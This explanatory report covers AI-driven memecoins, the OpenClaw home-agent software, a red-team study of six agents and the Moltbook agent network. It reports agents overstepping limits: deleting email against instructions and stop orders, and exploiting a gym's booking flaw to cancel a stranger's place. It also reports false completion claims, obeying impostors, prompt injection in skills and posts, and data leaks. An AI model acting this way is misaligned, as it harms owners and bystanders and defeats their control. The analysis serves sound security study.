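Sceptics see Truth Terminal as a mascot. The blog amistrongeryet calls the episode a story about crypto culture that reveals very little about AI, since people found the bot funny and gave it money for fun. Protos credits Ayrey's storytelling. Andreessen's posts also contributed by bringing the account a much bigger audience, as did swarms of simpler bots on X, which Lazar describes as existing only to spot popular jokes and advertise coins based on them.

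After the launch, Ayrey wrote that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling" and that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions. If every draft advertised a coin, his choice between drafts made little difference to what was posted. But the model was probably writing these drafts because traders were flooding it with messages about coins. To a large extent, GOAT's owners were prompting the advertisements for their own coin. It is therefore generous to call the bot's endorsement "unprompted", even if Ayrey never asked for it.

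The bot's posts were probably necessary for GOAT to rise as far as it did, but they didn't have to be skilful. The scare over the spelling mistake suggests that traders bought the coin because they believed an AI had written the posts, and a human comedian posing as a bot might have done equally well. Truth Terminal had enormous reach for a hobby project, with tens of thousands of wallets buying in, but it had little autonomy and needed no financial ability. Its success is therefore poor evidence that a 2024 model could have made money deliberately.

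### Turbo and the bots that followed

GPT-4 did far more practical work on Turbo, a memecoin from the spring of 2023, than Truth Terminal did on GOAT, though it had no social media following of its own. An Australia-based digital artist known as Rhett Mankind set up the project much as Jackson Greathouse Fall had set up HustleGPT. Mankind told GPT-4 that it was now MemeCoinGPT, put in $69 and asked for step-by-step instructions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million*).

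Mankind's Twitter followers voted for the name TurboToadToken from the model's suggestions. The model also wrote the prompt for an image generator that drew the logo, a toad in a space helmet. It advised him to spend years learning to program. He asked it to write the code instead, then spent several days fixing the errors with help from his followers.

The first launch cost him another $500 and failed immediately because a trading bot bought nearly all the coins. Mankind was ready to give up, but his followers voted for him to continue. GPT-4 then proposed that investors pay for a second launch and receive coins in proportion to their contributions, and this worked. By 10 May 2023, about two weeks later, Turbo was worth about $77 million in total, and Mankind still held a little over 10% of the coins. He had also sold enough to afford a house closer to his daughter's school, a much more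 solid gain than anything in Truth Terminal's wallet in October 2024.

Mankind paid for Turbo, debugged it and launched it twice, so Squiffs overstates the AI's role in calling it the first memecoin that an AI designed and launched entirely by itself. Squiffs gives Turbo's total value in October 2024 as $481 million. The code eventually worked, so the project got further than GPT-4 and Fall did with Green Gadget Guru. A memecoin is also easier for a model to start than a shop, because it needs no products. One early buyer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the story behind Turbo had caught his attention.

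After GOAT, other developers built bots to repeat the effect. Zerebro, from October 2024, drew on the Infinite Backrooms for its style. The paper that introduces it, *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), cites Truth Terminal's endorsement of GOAT as proof that stories written by an AI can move markets. Another chatbot, Luna, promoted a coin called Luna by Virtuals, which rose 8% on a day when several coins Truth Terminal had endorsed fell by more than 10%, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*. One day's price change is not enough to tell whether Luna's posts contributed to the rise.

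Fartcoin did better than any of them. According to Fortune (2024), an AI chatbot came up with the idea and an unidentified person launched it on pump.fun. By December 2024 its total value had reached $1 billion, which took Dogecoin, the best-known memecoin, eight years.

Truth Terminal's wallet held some Fartcoin, which finally produced spendable money. Ayrey set up a foundation to look after the wallet, and in January 2025 he and a finance committee discussed how to sell the Fartcoin without pushing down its price. They decided to sell part of it privately to an anonymous buyer, who had to agree not to resell it in a way that would affect the market, ChainCatcher reports. The foundation used some of the proceeds to buy more GOAT, which has since lost nearly all its value. Ayrey said the foundation could also afford to hire staff and buy computer hardware for the bot.

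## OpenClaw agents with full access to their owners' computers

In early 2026, OpenClaw became the best-known way to run an agent at home. It runs a model's commands on an ordinary computer, often the one that holds its owner's email, passwords and private files. It has no barrier like the one on Truth Terminal, which could not spend from its own wallet because Andy Ayrey made every payment.

In OpenClaw's best-documented accidents, one agent sent hundreds of unwanted text messages, and another deleted emails that its owner had wanted to review first. Nobody had asked either agent to do anything dangerous. Both owners worked in technology, one of them on AI safety.

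### From a WhatsApp relay to version 2.0

Willison (2026) traced OpenClaw's names through the history of its code. Peter Steinberger's program began on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for sending WhatsApp messages and answering them automatically. It became Clawdis in early December, Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Press accounts usually omit the first two names. From 19 December, the project's front page described the program more broadly, as a personal AI assistant.

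By 15 February the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, already more than the roughly 178,000 stars that Ecosyste.ms later counted for AutoGPT. UN University later put OpenClaw's figure at 247,000. Stars measure interest rather than use, but some of the interest turned into purchases. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer, to experiment with agents of this type, though he was wary of running OpenClaw itself. A shop assistant told him that the machines were selling fast. Shares in Raspberry Pi, which makes very cheap computers, rose by as much as 42% in a two-day rally that some reports attributed to OpenClaw. However, the company's chief executive had also just bought shares, and two traders told Reuters that the cause was unclear.

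Steinberger announced in mid-February that he was joining OpenAI. The project moved to a non-profit foundation in July, according to TechSpot (2026), and in August it released version 2026.8.1 under the name OpenClaw 2.0. By the project's own count, the release had 933 contributors and more than 16,000 code changes, about half of all changes since the project began. The new installer looks for AI subscriptions and models that the operator already has, and the operator does most of the remaining set-up in conversation with the agent. Several people can share one running agent, with permissions ranging from read-only access to full participation.

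InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that some users upgraded without trouble, while others lost their automations or could no longer connect to their model. Excitement about OpenClaw had faded by then, which TechSpot attributes to larger companies copying the idea in products such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. TechSpot also notes that the most popular comment about the release on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, was a question about who was still using OpenClaw.

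OpenClaw's development continued nonetheless, with the release of *v2026.10.1* (2026) in the autumn. In November Anthropic, whose models many OpenClaw users had been running, published *Building always-on agents* (2026). The guide taught customers to build agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act, which had been a risky hobby in January.

### How a message becomes an action

OpenClaw's gateway is a program that runs continuously on the operator's machine and connects a language model to messaging apps, files, tools and timers. When the operator writes to the agent on WhatsApp, for example, the gateway combines the message with the agent's standing files and the earlier conversation, then sends all of it to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The gateway carries out any commands the model returns and sends the model's final answer back to WhatsApp.

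A stranger who messages the agent normally has to wait for the operator's approval, according to the introduction published with OpenClaw's code. This check does not cover emails or web pages that the agent reads. The agent's commands also run directly on the operator's machine unless the operator sets up a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the machine.

The standing files are plain text. According to Shapira and colleagues, AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, TOOLS.md has notes on using the tools, USER.md describes the operator, and IDENTITY.md and SOUL.md cover the agent's name and character. On the first launch, the operator names the agent and chooses its personality in a scripted conversation, and the answers go into these files. The gateway sends the files to the model on every turn.

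The most famous of the standing files is SOUL.md. *SOUL.md*, a short web essay signed by Steinberger's agent Clawd, traces the idea to December 2025, when researchers found that Claude could partly reconstruct a document Anthropic had used to shape its character. The essay defines a soul document as a text about "who an AI is", as opposed to what it can do. The SOUL.md file doesn't change the model, only adds to the text it reads, so the same model can be curt with one operator and chatty with another. The agent can rewrite SOUL.md and all the other standing files, so anyone who can persuade it to edit them can change how it behaves from then on.

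To retain facts between conversations, the agent keeps a daily log and a shorter file of long-term notes, which it can search.

Two kinds of timer start the agent when nobody has written to it. The heartbeat continues the main conversation every half hour. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) documents the version from early January, in which the standing message was an instruction to consider outstanding tasks and "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day. That wording gives the model some freedom to find its own work. A scheduled job runs at a set time, such as a weather report at seven every morning. It can run in a separate conversation and send the result to a chosen app.

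Skills are packages that teach the agent to use more applications. Operators can download them from a public library called ClawHub. Because the agent follows the instructions in a skill, a malicious one can make it act against its owner. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, demonstrated how easily an attacker could reach users through ClawHub (Krebs on Security, 2026).

The last part is compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that recent messages stay word for word and that the full conversation remains on the disk. On its next turn, however, the model sees only the summary and the recent messages. Compaction happens automatically unless the operator turns it off.

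Just before compacting, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save anything important to its memory files. But the model has to recognise what is important, and it can easily miss a condition that the operator mentioned once, hundreds of messages ago. The same condition would be much less likely to be lost if it were in AGENTS.md, because the gateway sends that file afresh every time.

### What users got for their money

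The most impressive stories about OpenClaw are the hardest to check. Krebs on Security quotes the security company Snyk describing developers who built websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep, and users who ran "entire companies" through the agent. Such testimonials come without financial accounts or customer numbers.

The uses that lasted are more modest. On user forums, TechSpot found people who had the agent watch an inbox and alert them only when something mattered, summarise regular scans of a network, compare flights or manage a media library. In one of OpenClaw's own examples, the agent watches for emails from a child's school and passes on homework deadlines. In another, the operator's brother texts to ask which iPad the operator bought for their father, and the agent finds the receipt and sends him the answer.

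The iPad errand might save five minutes, but to do it the agent needs to read the operator's text messages, search years of email and write to a relative in the operator's name. The basic difficulty with this type of home assistant is that even trivial errands need broad permissions, which remain in place afterwards.

The software is free, so the running cost is mostly the model's. An operator can use an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, run a model on their own hardware or pay a provider per token. Payment per token makes even an idle agent expensive, because every heartbeat sends text to the model. The following sum uses assumed figures of 10,000 tokens per heartbeat and $5 per million tokens:

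- One heartbeat costs 10,000 × $5 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.05.
- A half-hourly timer goes off 48 times a day, which costs $2.40.
- Thirty days cost $72, before the agent has done anything useful.

A cheaper model or a longer interval would reduce this bill considerably, and a long conversation that the gateway resends each time would increase it. Maintenance also takes time. TechSpot reports complaints through July 2026 that the gateway would not start after updates, and an assistant that needs regular repairs can easily take more time than it saves.

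### Chris Boyd's 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) reports that he first had it email him a news digest at 5.30 every morning. He then gave it access to iMessage. The agent sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and also messaged random contacts.

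The trouble began with the second permission, which gave the agent access to iMessage. The digest went only to Boyd, so a fault would have filled only his own inbox. Through iMessage, the agent could message anyone in his contacts without their consent.

Neither Boyd nor Steinberger has given a technical cause. The model may have decided to send each message, or a fault in the surrounding program may have repeated them. The case is therefore weak evidence about how AI models behave, and the headline's "goes rogue" is a guess. It is better evidence about permissions, because the agent could send messages without asking and nothing stopped it after ten or even a hundred. A daily limit on messages would have contained the damage in either case.

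Steinberger defended the project in the full Bloomberg report, published by The Star as *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*. He said OpenClaw was "simply not done yet", that the main security breaches came from users who had not read the guidelines, and that he meant it for technically skilled people who understood the risks. Boyd, a software engineer, was clearly skilled enough, since he later wrote his own security patches for the program. If he could not foresee what one extra permission would do, few of the people who installed OpenClaw that winter could have.

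### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. For weeks she had used an OpenClaw agent to tidy a small test inbox, and it had worked well. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about it and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6.00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, finally in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands. One, which it had labelled a "nuclear option", would put everything older than 15 February in the trash except emails on a list to keep. Another included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.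 Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended the processes by hand.

She attributes this to compaction. By her account, the real inbox was so large that reading it filled the model's working space, so OpenClaw condensed the conversation into a summary. The summary left out her instruction to wait, which left the model with a job about deleting email and no condition attached.

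The weeks of testing had given her false confidence, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. She had only tested whether the agent obeyed the instruction while it was still in its context. The instruction was also the only safeguard, so once compaction removed it, the agent could run delete commands without her approval.

Compaction does not fully explain the accident, because Yue's orders to stop came after the deleting had started, so an earlier summary could not have removed them. The orders may have waited in a queue behind the running job, or the model may have read them and carried on. The screenshot is consistent with both. Yue was not certain about the cause. Before the accident she had removed every line she could find in the agent's files that told it to be proactive, but she said afterwards that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's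 *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete them. The command in the screenshot moves emails to the trash, where the owner can usually recover them for a while, so Yue may have lost little permanently.

Afterwards the agent apologised, promised not to do it again and wrote a rule into its memory to show a plan and get approval before acting. A memory file survives compaction, so the rule was more durable than an instruction given in the conversation. The model still had to find and follow it, whereas a setting that blocks deletion does not depend on the model's memory. Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake".

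### A stranger's place in a gym class

In August 2026, an Australian man's OpenClaw agent caused harm by doing roughly what he had asked, whereas Boyd's and Yue's agents had done things their owners did not want at all. The man, whom reports call Andrew, works in the AI industry and wanted a place in a sold-out fitness class. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that his agent found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to book him into classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

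Andrew then asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. The agent found that the system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it tested this on the person at the top of the list. The test worked, so that person lost their place and Andrew moved from fourth to third. He asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it replied that it could not add the person back, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026).

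Andrew gave the agent a goal, and it chose the method without consulting him. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about six months old. The weakness was in somebody else's system and the cancellation required no special permission on Andrew's computer, so a sandbox there would have made no difference.

### Control panels open to the internet

Operators manage OpenClaw through a web page that only they should be able to reach, but some have set it up so that anyone on the internet can open it. O'Reilly warned that an outsider can then read the agent's full configuration, including the keys to every service it uses, and months of private messages and attachments. The outsider can also message the operator's contacts in the operator's name, and hide or alter messages before the operator sees them.

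In a cursory search, O'Reilly found hundreds of such installations. Much larger numbers have circulated since, including 245,000 exposed servers in an OpenClaw News (2026) headline about four critical flaws found by the security company Cyera. An OpenClaw agent writes that site, so the headline is poor evidence for the figure, but even careful scans can produce very different counts because "exposed" has several meanings.

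A scan contacts internet addresses in bulk and records which ones respond the way OpenClaw does. The broadest count includes every address that responds this way, even if it then requires a password. A narrower count includes only installations running a version known to be faulty. O'Reilly's warning concerned a still narrower category, control panels whose contents a stranger can actually read. A count that adds up several weeks of results will also include machines that their owners have already closed off or deleted. The number of servers also doesn't show how many victims there are, because one enthusiast may run five servers and a rented test machine may contain nothing worth stealing.

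There is little evidence of actual theft. Michael Freeman of the security company Armis told Bloomberg that attackers had breached some of its customers through OpenClaw, but he gave no details. Krebs on Security describes a better-documented attack from early 2026, in which someone tampered with an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant. The attack put a copy of OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers whose owners had never chosen to run an agent.

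Even with the control panel closed, an attacker can trick an agent into passing on private data if the agent has access to that data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Kasimir Schulz of the security company HiddenLayer told Bloomberg that OpenClaw has all three. It needs them for most of what makes it useful, such as reading and answering email.

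Version 2.0 reduced some of these risks. It keeps passwords out of the chat history and the text the model reads, can confine the agent's file access to one folder, and cancels a standing approval if the automation it covers changes. But TechSpot points out that the sandbox is still off by default. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he would not be comfortable running such an agent without isolating it first, and that he thinks many people simply start it on their laptop.

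### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

The best evidence about how OpenClaw agents treat strangers comes from *Agents of Chaos*, the two-week experiment in which twenty AI researchers tested six of these agents. Four of them, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, and the other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's owner mostly communicated with it through the chat service Discord. Most testers approached the agents as outsiders.

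Shapira and colleagues report sixteen cases. They were looking for weaknesses and did not record every failed attempt, so the cases show what can happen but not how often. For example, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. A hobbyist's agent is unlikely to face twenty determined testers. However, it often has access to real bank details, whereas the most sensitive records in the experiment belonged to an invented person.

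The agents needed a lot of help before anyone could test them. People helped them open accounts with the email provider Proton Mail and installed the mail program and parts of the browser by hand. When talking to an agent did not fix a problem, the researchers used a separate coding assistant on its machine, which usually worked better. Once the email worked, the agents had to send greetings to members of the lab. Some could not find the right address, and a person had to correct them.

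Ash soon undid this work. Natalie Shapira, who was not its owner, emailed it a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message. Under pressure, it proposed wiping its whole email set-up, asked for confirmation, and did so. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on Proton's servers. Ash had destroyed only its own access. Its owner wrote, "You broke my toy," and reinstalled everything himself.

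The agents did refuse many requests, but a small change in the request was often enough to get a different answer:

| What the agents refused | What they did |
|---|---|
| Jarvis would not give an outsider the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. | It sent the outsider the whole email, with the number in it. |
| Ash would not obey an outsider who had taken its owner's display name in a channel they both already used. | It obeyed the same person in a new private channel. |
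| Doug would not move a file for an outsider. | Mira moved one when the same person asked. |

Ash recognised the impostor in the old channel because changing a Discord name does not change the user's fixed identification number. In the new channel, Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and relied on the name alone. It deleted its own memory and character files on the impostor's orders and accepted a new administrator.

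Shapira and colleagues trace such failures partly to the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. An agent cannot reliably tell whose instructions it should follow, so it tends to satisfy whoever is most insistent. After one outsider invented a deadline, Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another outsider persuaded Ash to follow rules in a document that he could still edit. When he later changed the rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from the Discord server.

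Guilt was also an effective way to manipulate the agent Ash. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them complained. He rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash had deleted the names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it had no way to mute anyone and answered the next message each time. The dispute ended as soon as Ash's owner sent it a single message saying that the server was its own.

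The agents refused most firmly when a request looked like an attack. One agent turned down more than fourteen attempts to pass off ordinary text as a command from the system's administrators. It also decoded a hidden instruction to spread false information to other agents, and refused to pass it on. Another agent would not forge the sender of an email, even when the tester presented the request as a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had given away so much, would not alter the stored emails directly, although it had the technical access.

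Doug and Mira both rejected an email that claimed an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, but their reasoning was weak. They checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, and an impostor in control of that account would also have said yes.

The agents sometimes helped one another. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers asked it to teach Mira. Its first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked the download. Mira worked out how their setups differed, Doug suggested an alternative address, and the download succeeded. After the request to move a file, Doug also warned Mira that the same person was trying the same approach on both of them, and they agreed to be more careful. Their owner had prompted them to check their email and handle the replies, but nobody had told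 them to discuss the request.

Agents could also start tasks that had no end point. When a tester asked Ash to keep watch on a file, it set up two background programs with no stopping point and reported that the job was complete. In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days. Along the way, they designed a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens without the owner's agreement. Those tokens would have cost at most $3.60, even at GPT-4's 2023 launch prices.

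The idea for that test came from a false alarm. Two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them talking.

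## Moltbook and how much of it the agents did themselves

Many readers of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may have overlooked the humans involved, as Flux's owner did. After the site opened on 28 January 2026, its agents appeared to found religions, debate whether they were conscious and plot against humans. People were behind some of the most striking posts, and researchers still disagree about how much of the rest the agents did themselves.

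### How an agent joined and what it posted

Moltbook looks like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. Its co-founder Matt Schlicht reportedly had his OpenClaw agent write the code. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators added the site to OpenClaw as a skill. The agent registered with a single request, and its operator confirmed ownership by email and a post on X. The agent then added Moltbook to the checklist it read on each heartbeat. Every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February, it downloaded a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and followed them. The instructions were to read the feed and perhaps comment or post.

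Agents got no reward for taking part and posted because posting was on the checklist. The people who ran Moltbook could therefore edit one file and change what tens of thousands of agents did at their next check.

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from Moltbook's first 40 days. The "general" community held 63% of them, and 64% of its posts were automated commands to create cryptocurrency, which made up about 40% of all posts. Elsewhere, agents discussed software, memory and their own nature in almost every community, whatever its name. For example, agents in the chess community discussed many subjects but not chess.

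Moltbook became famous for stranger posts. On 29 January an agent announced that "The Church of Molt is open", with 63 seats left for prophets, and called its followers Crustafarians. Other agents wrote manifestos about the end of humanity or discussed a secret language. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity" and that a memecoin rose 1,800% on the excitement.

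ChaosGPT had talked about destroying humanity because its operator gave it a villain's role. Readers of Moltbook could not see any such instruction, so the hostile posts looked like something the agents had come up with among themselves. Hostile posts were also rare, and even in the site's first days only 0.43% of all posts matched Li's keywords for anti-human content.

### What became of the site

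Within days the security company Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The database listed about 1.5 million agents belonging to roughly 17,000 human accounts. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could also post as any agent. Moltbook went offline, reset every agent's login key and reopened on 3 February.

The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that a person exploited this hole to write one dramatic post under an agent's name. Li adds that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed on the site. This is the firmest evidence of human authorship because it concerns particular posts rather than statistics.

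On 10 March Meta said it had agreed to buy Moltbook, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, and that Meta did not disclose the price.

By then fewer agents were active. The number active in a day had peaked at 33,790 on 11 February. When Zerhoudi's group stopped collecting data on 9 March, 93% of agents with at least five posts or comments had been silent for more than two days, though some may have come back after such a short gap. The site was still online in July. Posting evidently continued after the sale, since the October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts.

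### Telling a timer from a person

Li tried to infer from the timing of posts whether agents were acting on their own or being prompted by people. An agent acting on its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals. A person prompts an agent between meals, meetings and sleep, so the gaps between posts should vary widely. Li measured this variation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean puts hourly and daily posters on the same scale.

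Two invented agents show the calculation. Each makes six posts in 20 hours, which leaves five gaps.

| | Agent on a timer | Agent prompted by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in hours | 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1, 3.9 | 0.5, 0.5, 14, 1, 4 |
| Mean gap | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Sum of squared differences from the mean | 0.10 | 133.5 |
| That sum divided by five | 0.02 | 26.7 |
| Standard deviation (the square root) | 0.14 | 5.17 |
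| Coefficient of variation | 0.04 | 1.29 |

Li treats a coefficient below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy, one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting, and anything in between as mixed. The calculation uses only posts, because an agent may comment at any moment in reply to others. It also ignores gaps of less than a second, which probably come from duplicates.

### The forced reset

When Moltbook reopened, every agent needed a new login key, which a human had to install. Li treats this as a natural experiment, since operators who were actively prompting their agents would notice and reconnect quickly, while an agent left to itself would stay offline until its owner checked on it. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% of all the authors Li had classified, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

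The outage itself might explain some of it. Li's published method removes only very short gaps, so it treats the outage, which Li says lasted 44 hours, as a gap like any other. Adding one 44-hour gap to the timer agent in the table raises its coefficient from 0.04 to 1.40, higher than that of the human-prompted agent. An agent that posted before and after the outage could therefore look human-driven only because the site had been down, and the early returners probably included many such agents.

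The dates also conflict. Li says the outage began on 31 January in one passage and 1 February in another, and only the later date gives 44 hours. Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded a spike in activity on 2 February, when the site should have been offline whichever date is right. Even if the result holds up, it mainly identifies agents with attentive owners, who may or may not have chosen what the agents posted.

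### Where the 54% comes from

According to a widely repeated figure, humans drove 54% of Moltbook's activity. The figure comes from the same paper, which combines an early analysis with a longer one and uses the same cut-offs for both.

| | Early analysis | Extended analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Posts up to | 5 February | 10 February |
| Minimum posts per author | 3 | 5 |
| Authors classified | 7,807 | 9,838 |
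| Regular (below 0.5) | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1.0) | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1.0) | 36.9% | 54.8% |

Part of the increase from 36.9% to 54.8% follows from the higher minimum number of posts, so the increase need not mean that humans became more involved. An author with three posts has only two gaps, and the coefficient of two gaps cannot exceed 1 by the formula used above, or about 1.4 by a common variant. Requiring five posts removes these authors from the count.

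The extended analysis also includes more of the period after Moltbook shortened its timer. An agent that posted every four hours for a day and then every half hour for a day, following the change in the site's instructions, would have a coefficient of about 1.24. It would count as irregular even though no person had intervened.

The 54.8% is a share of the authors Li could classify, and does not directly measure the share of posts or comments. It represents 5,387 of the 55,932 authors in the data, or just under 10%. Another 82% had posted fewer than five times, so Li could not classify them. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the early analysis, almost all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator running a script.

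Just over half of the authors who posted five or more times did so at irregular intervals, which is the accurate version of the famous figure.

### What the timing cannot detect

An agent that posts on a perfectly regular schedule may still be carrying out a human's idea. If an operator writes in SOUL.md that the agent is the prophet of a lobster religion, the agent can preach every four hours without further input, and Li's method will count it as autonomous. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that most Moltbook agents were closer to directed personas than independent actors, because people wrote the files that defined their beliefs and posting habits. That is a little too strong, since OpenClaw agents can rewrite those files, but the timing of an agent's posts can't show who wrote its files.

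It is just as easy to mistake an automated account for one operated by a human. An agent's timing may be uneven because it checks the site on schedule but decides not to post, retries after hitting a limit, or stops when somebody closes a laptop. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active in March and found 99 of them irregular yet plainly automated. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Their test included comments, so it isn't a direct check of Li's, but it shows that uneven timing is poor evidence that a human is operating an account.

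Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, gives a more telling example. Li traces the talk of consciousness to an irregular author, apparently an agent called Dominus, whose post on 28 January was about error correction. That same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one, too quickly for a person to have typed it. A program evidently sent the comment, although Dominus's owner may still have suggested the subject.

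Lewis thinks the agents got their reflective voice from text like OpenClaw's standard SOUL.md, which opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." If so, their reflective posts required neither a prompt from the owner nor an inner awakening, because thousands of agents had started from the same few human-written lines.

Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with irregular authors, one with a mixed author, and two with authors who had posted too little to classify. Four classifiable cases are too few to rule out chance. Regular authors were only 15% of the extended sample, so four authors picked at random would include no regular author about half the time, or 29% of the time based on the early sample. The method also finds the first post that contains certain keywords, which may not be the post that others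 copied.

The timing of posts doesn't settle the question either. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that activity peaked during North American and European business hours. This suggests that operators were triggering posts, but agents could also have been posting on their own during those hours because that is when people have their computers switched on.

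Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method against. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (November 2026) concludes that public traces can't establish how far the agents acted on their own decisions. That is probably right for the site as a whole, though individual hoaxes and machine-written comments are easy enough to identify.

### The checklist and the spam

Changes to Moltbook's own instructions show more clearly what drove the agents' activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old copies of the instruction files from the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and compared activity before and after each change. On 8 February the site limited what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March the site added a checklist that included an instruction not to post just because time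 had passed, and posts fell by 48%.

These comparisons have no control group, and the last one covers only four days after the change. The March checklist also encouraged agents to upvote what they enjoyed, but the share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. Still, a few lines of instructions from the site's owners could affect the agents as a group more than anything the agents wrote to one another.

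A small number of operators could also flood the site. 10a Labs found two spam campaigns, one of which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute. Zerhoudi's group concluded that there were no bot farms, because almost all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had only one agent each. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of these had no picture or biography, as throwaway accounts often do.

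Some posts contained instructions intended for any agent that read them. 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts and judged 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these were manipulative or abusive in tone, and the company admits that its manipulative category may be too broad. It classed a more serious group of 3,378 posts, 1.48% of the total, as malicious. These included attempts to collect passwords, run commands on the operator's computer and get agents to install untrustworthy skills, often in the middle of ordinary technical discussions.

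This was prompt injection on an open forum, where one post could reach thousands of agents with access to their owners' files. The figure of 3,378 counts posts, so it doesn't show how many agents read or obeyed the instructions. Agents also gave away secrets in their own public posts, where Brach and colleagues found service keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.

### Whether numbers gave the agents power

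Agents picked up ideas from one another. On 29 January AI-Noon, the assistant of a Muslim household in Singapore, described *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars check before accepting a saying as authentic. An agent called eudaemon_0 borrowed the idea as a way to check who had written and reviewed a skill. Lewis counts more than 4,600 posts and comments by other agents that used the word by 8 February. Some of these may be repeated spam, but the term clearly spread far beyond the first two agents.

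Agents would have needed to keep in touch to act together, and they rarely did. In Zerhoudi's data, 91% of authors never commented under their own posts, and only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% or more on human networks. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) also finds mostly one-way exchanges on Moltbook and many more two-way ones on Reddit. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia find that popularity and attention on Moltbook followed some of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, but such patterns can arise without shared purpose.

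Moltbook moved the price of a memecoin, exposed operators' passwords and helped its founders sell a company, but traders, careless set-ups and Meta's interest in agents account for most of these effects. The research contains no clear case of agents meeting on the site and then carrying out a joint plan elsewhere. Early-2026 agents seem to have had little more power as a group than they had separately, and the group was much easier for an outsider to exploit. The group's influence on a single agent could still matter, and may have done so with MJ Rathbun, an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer in February 2026.

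## The agent that attacked a software maintainer

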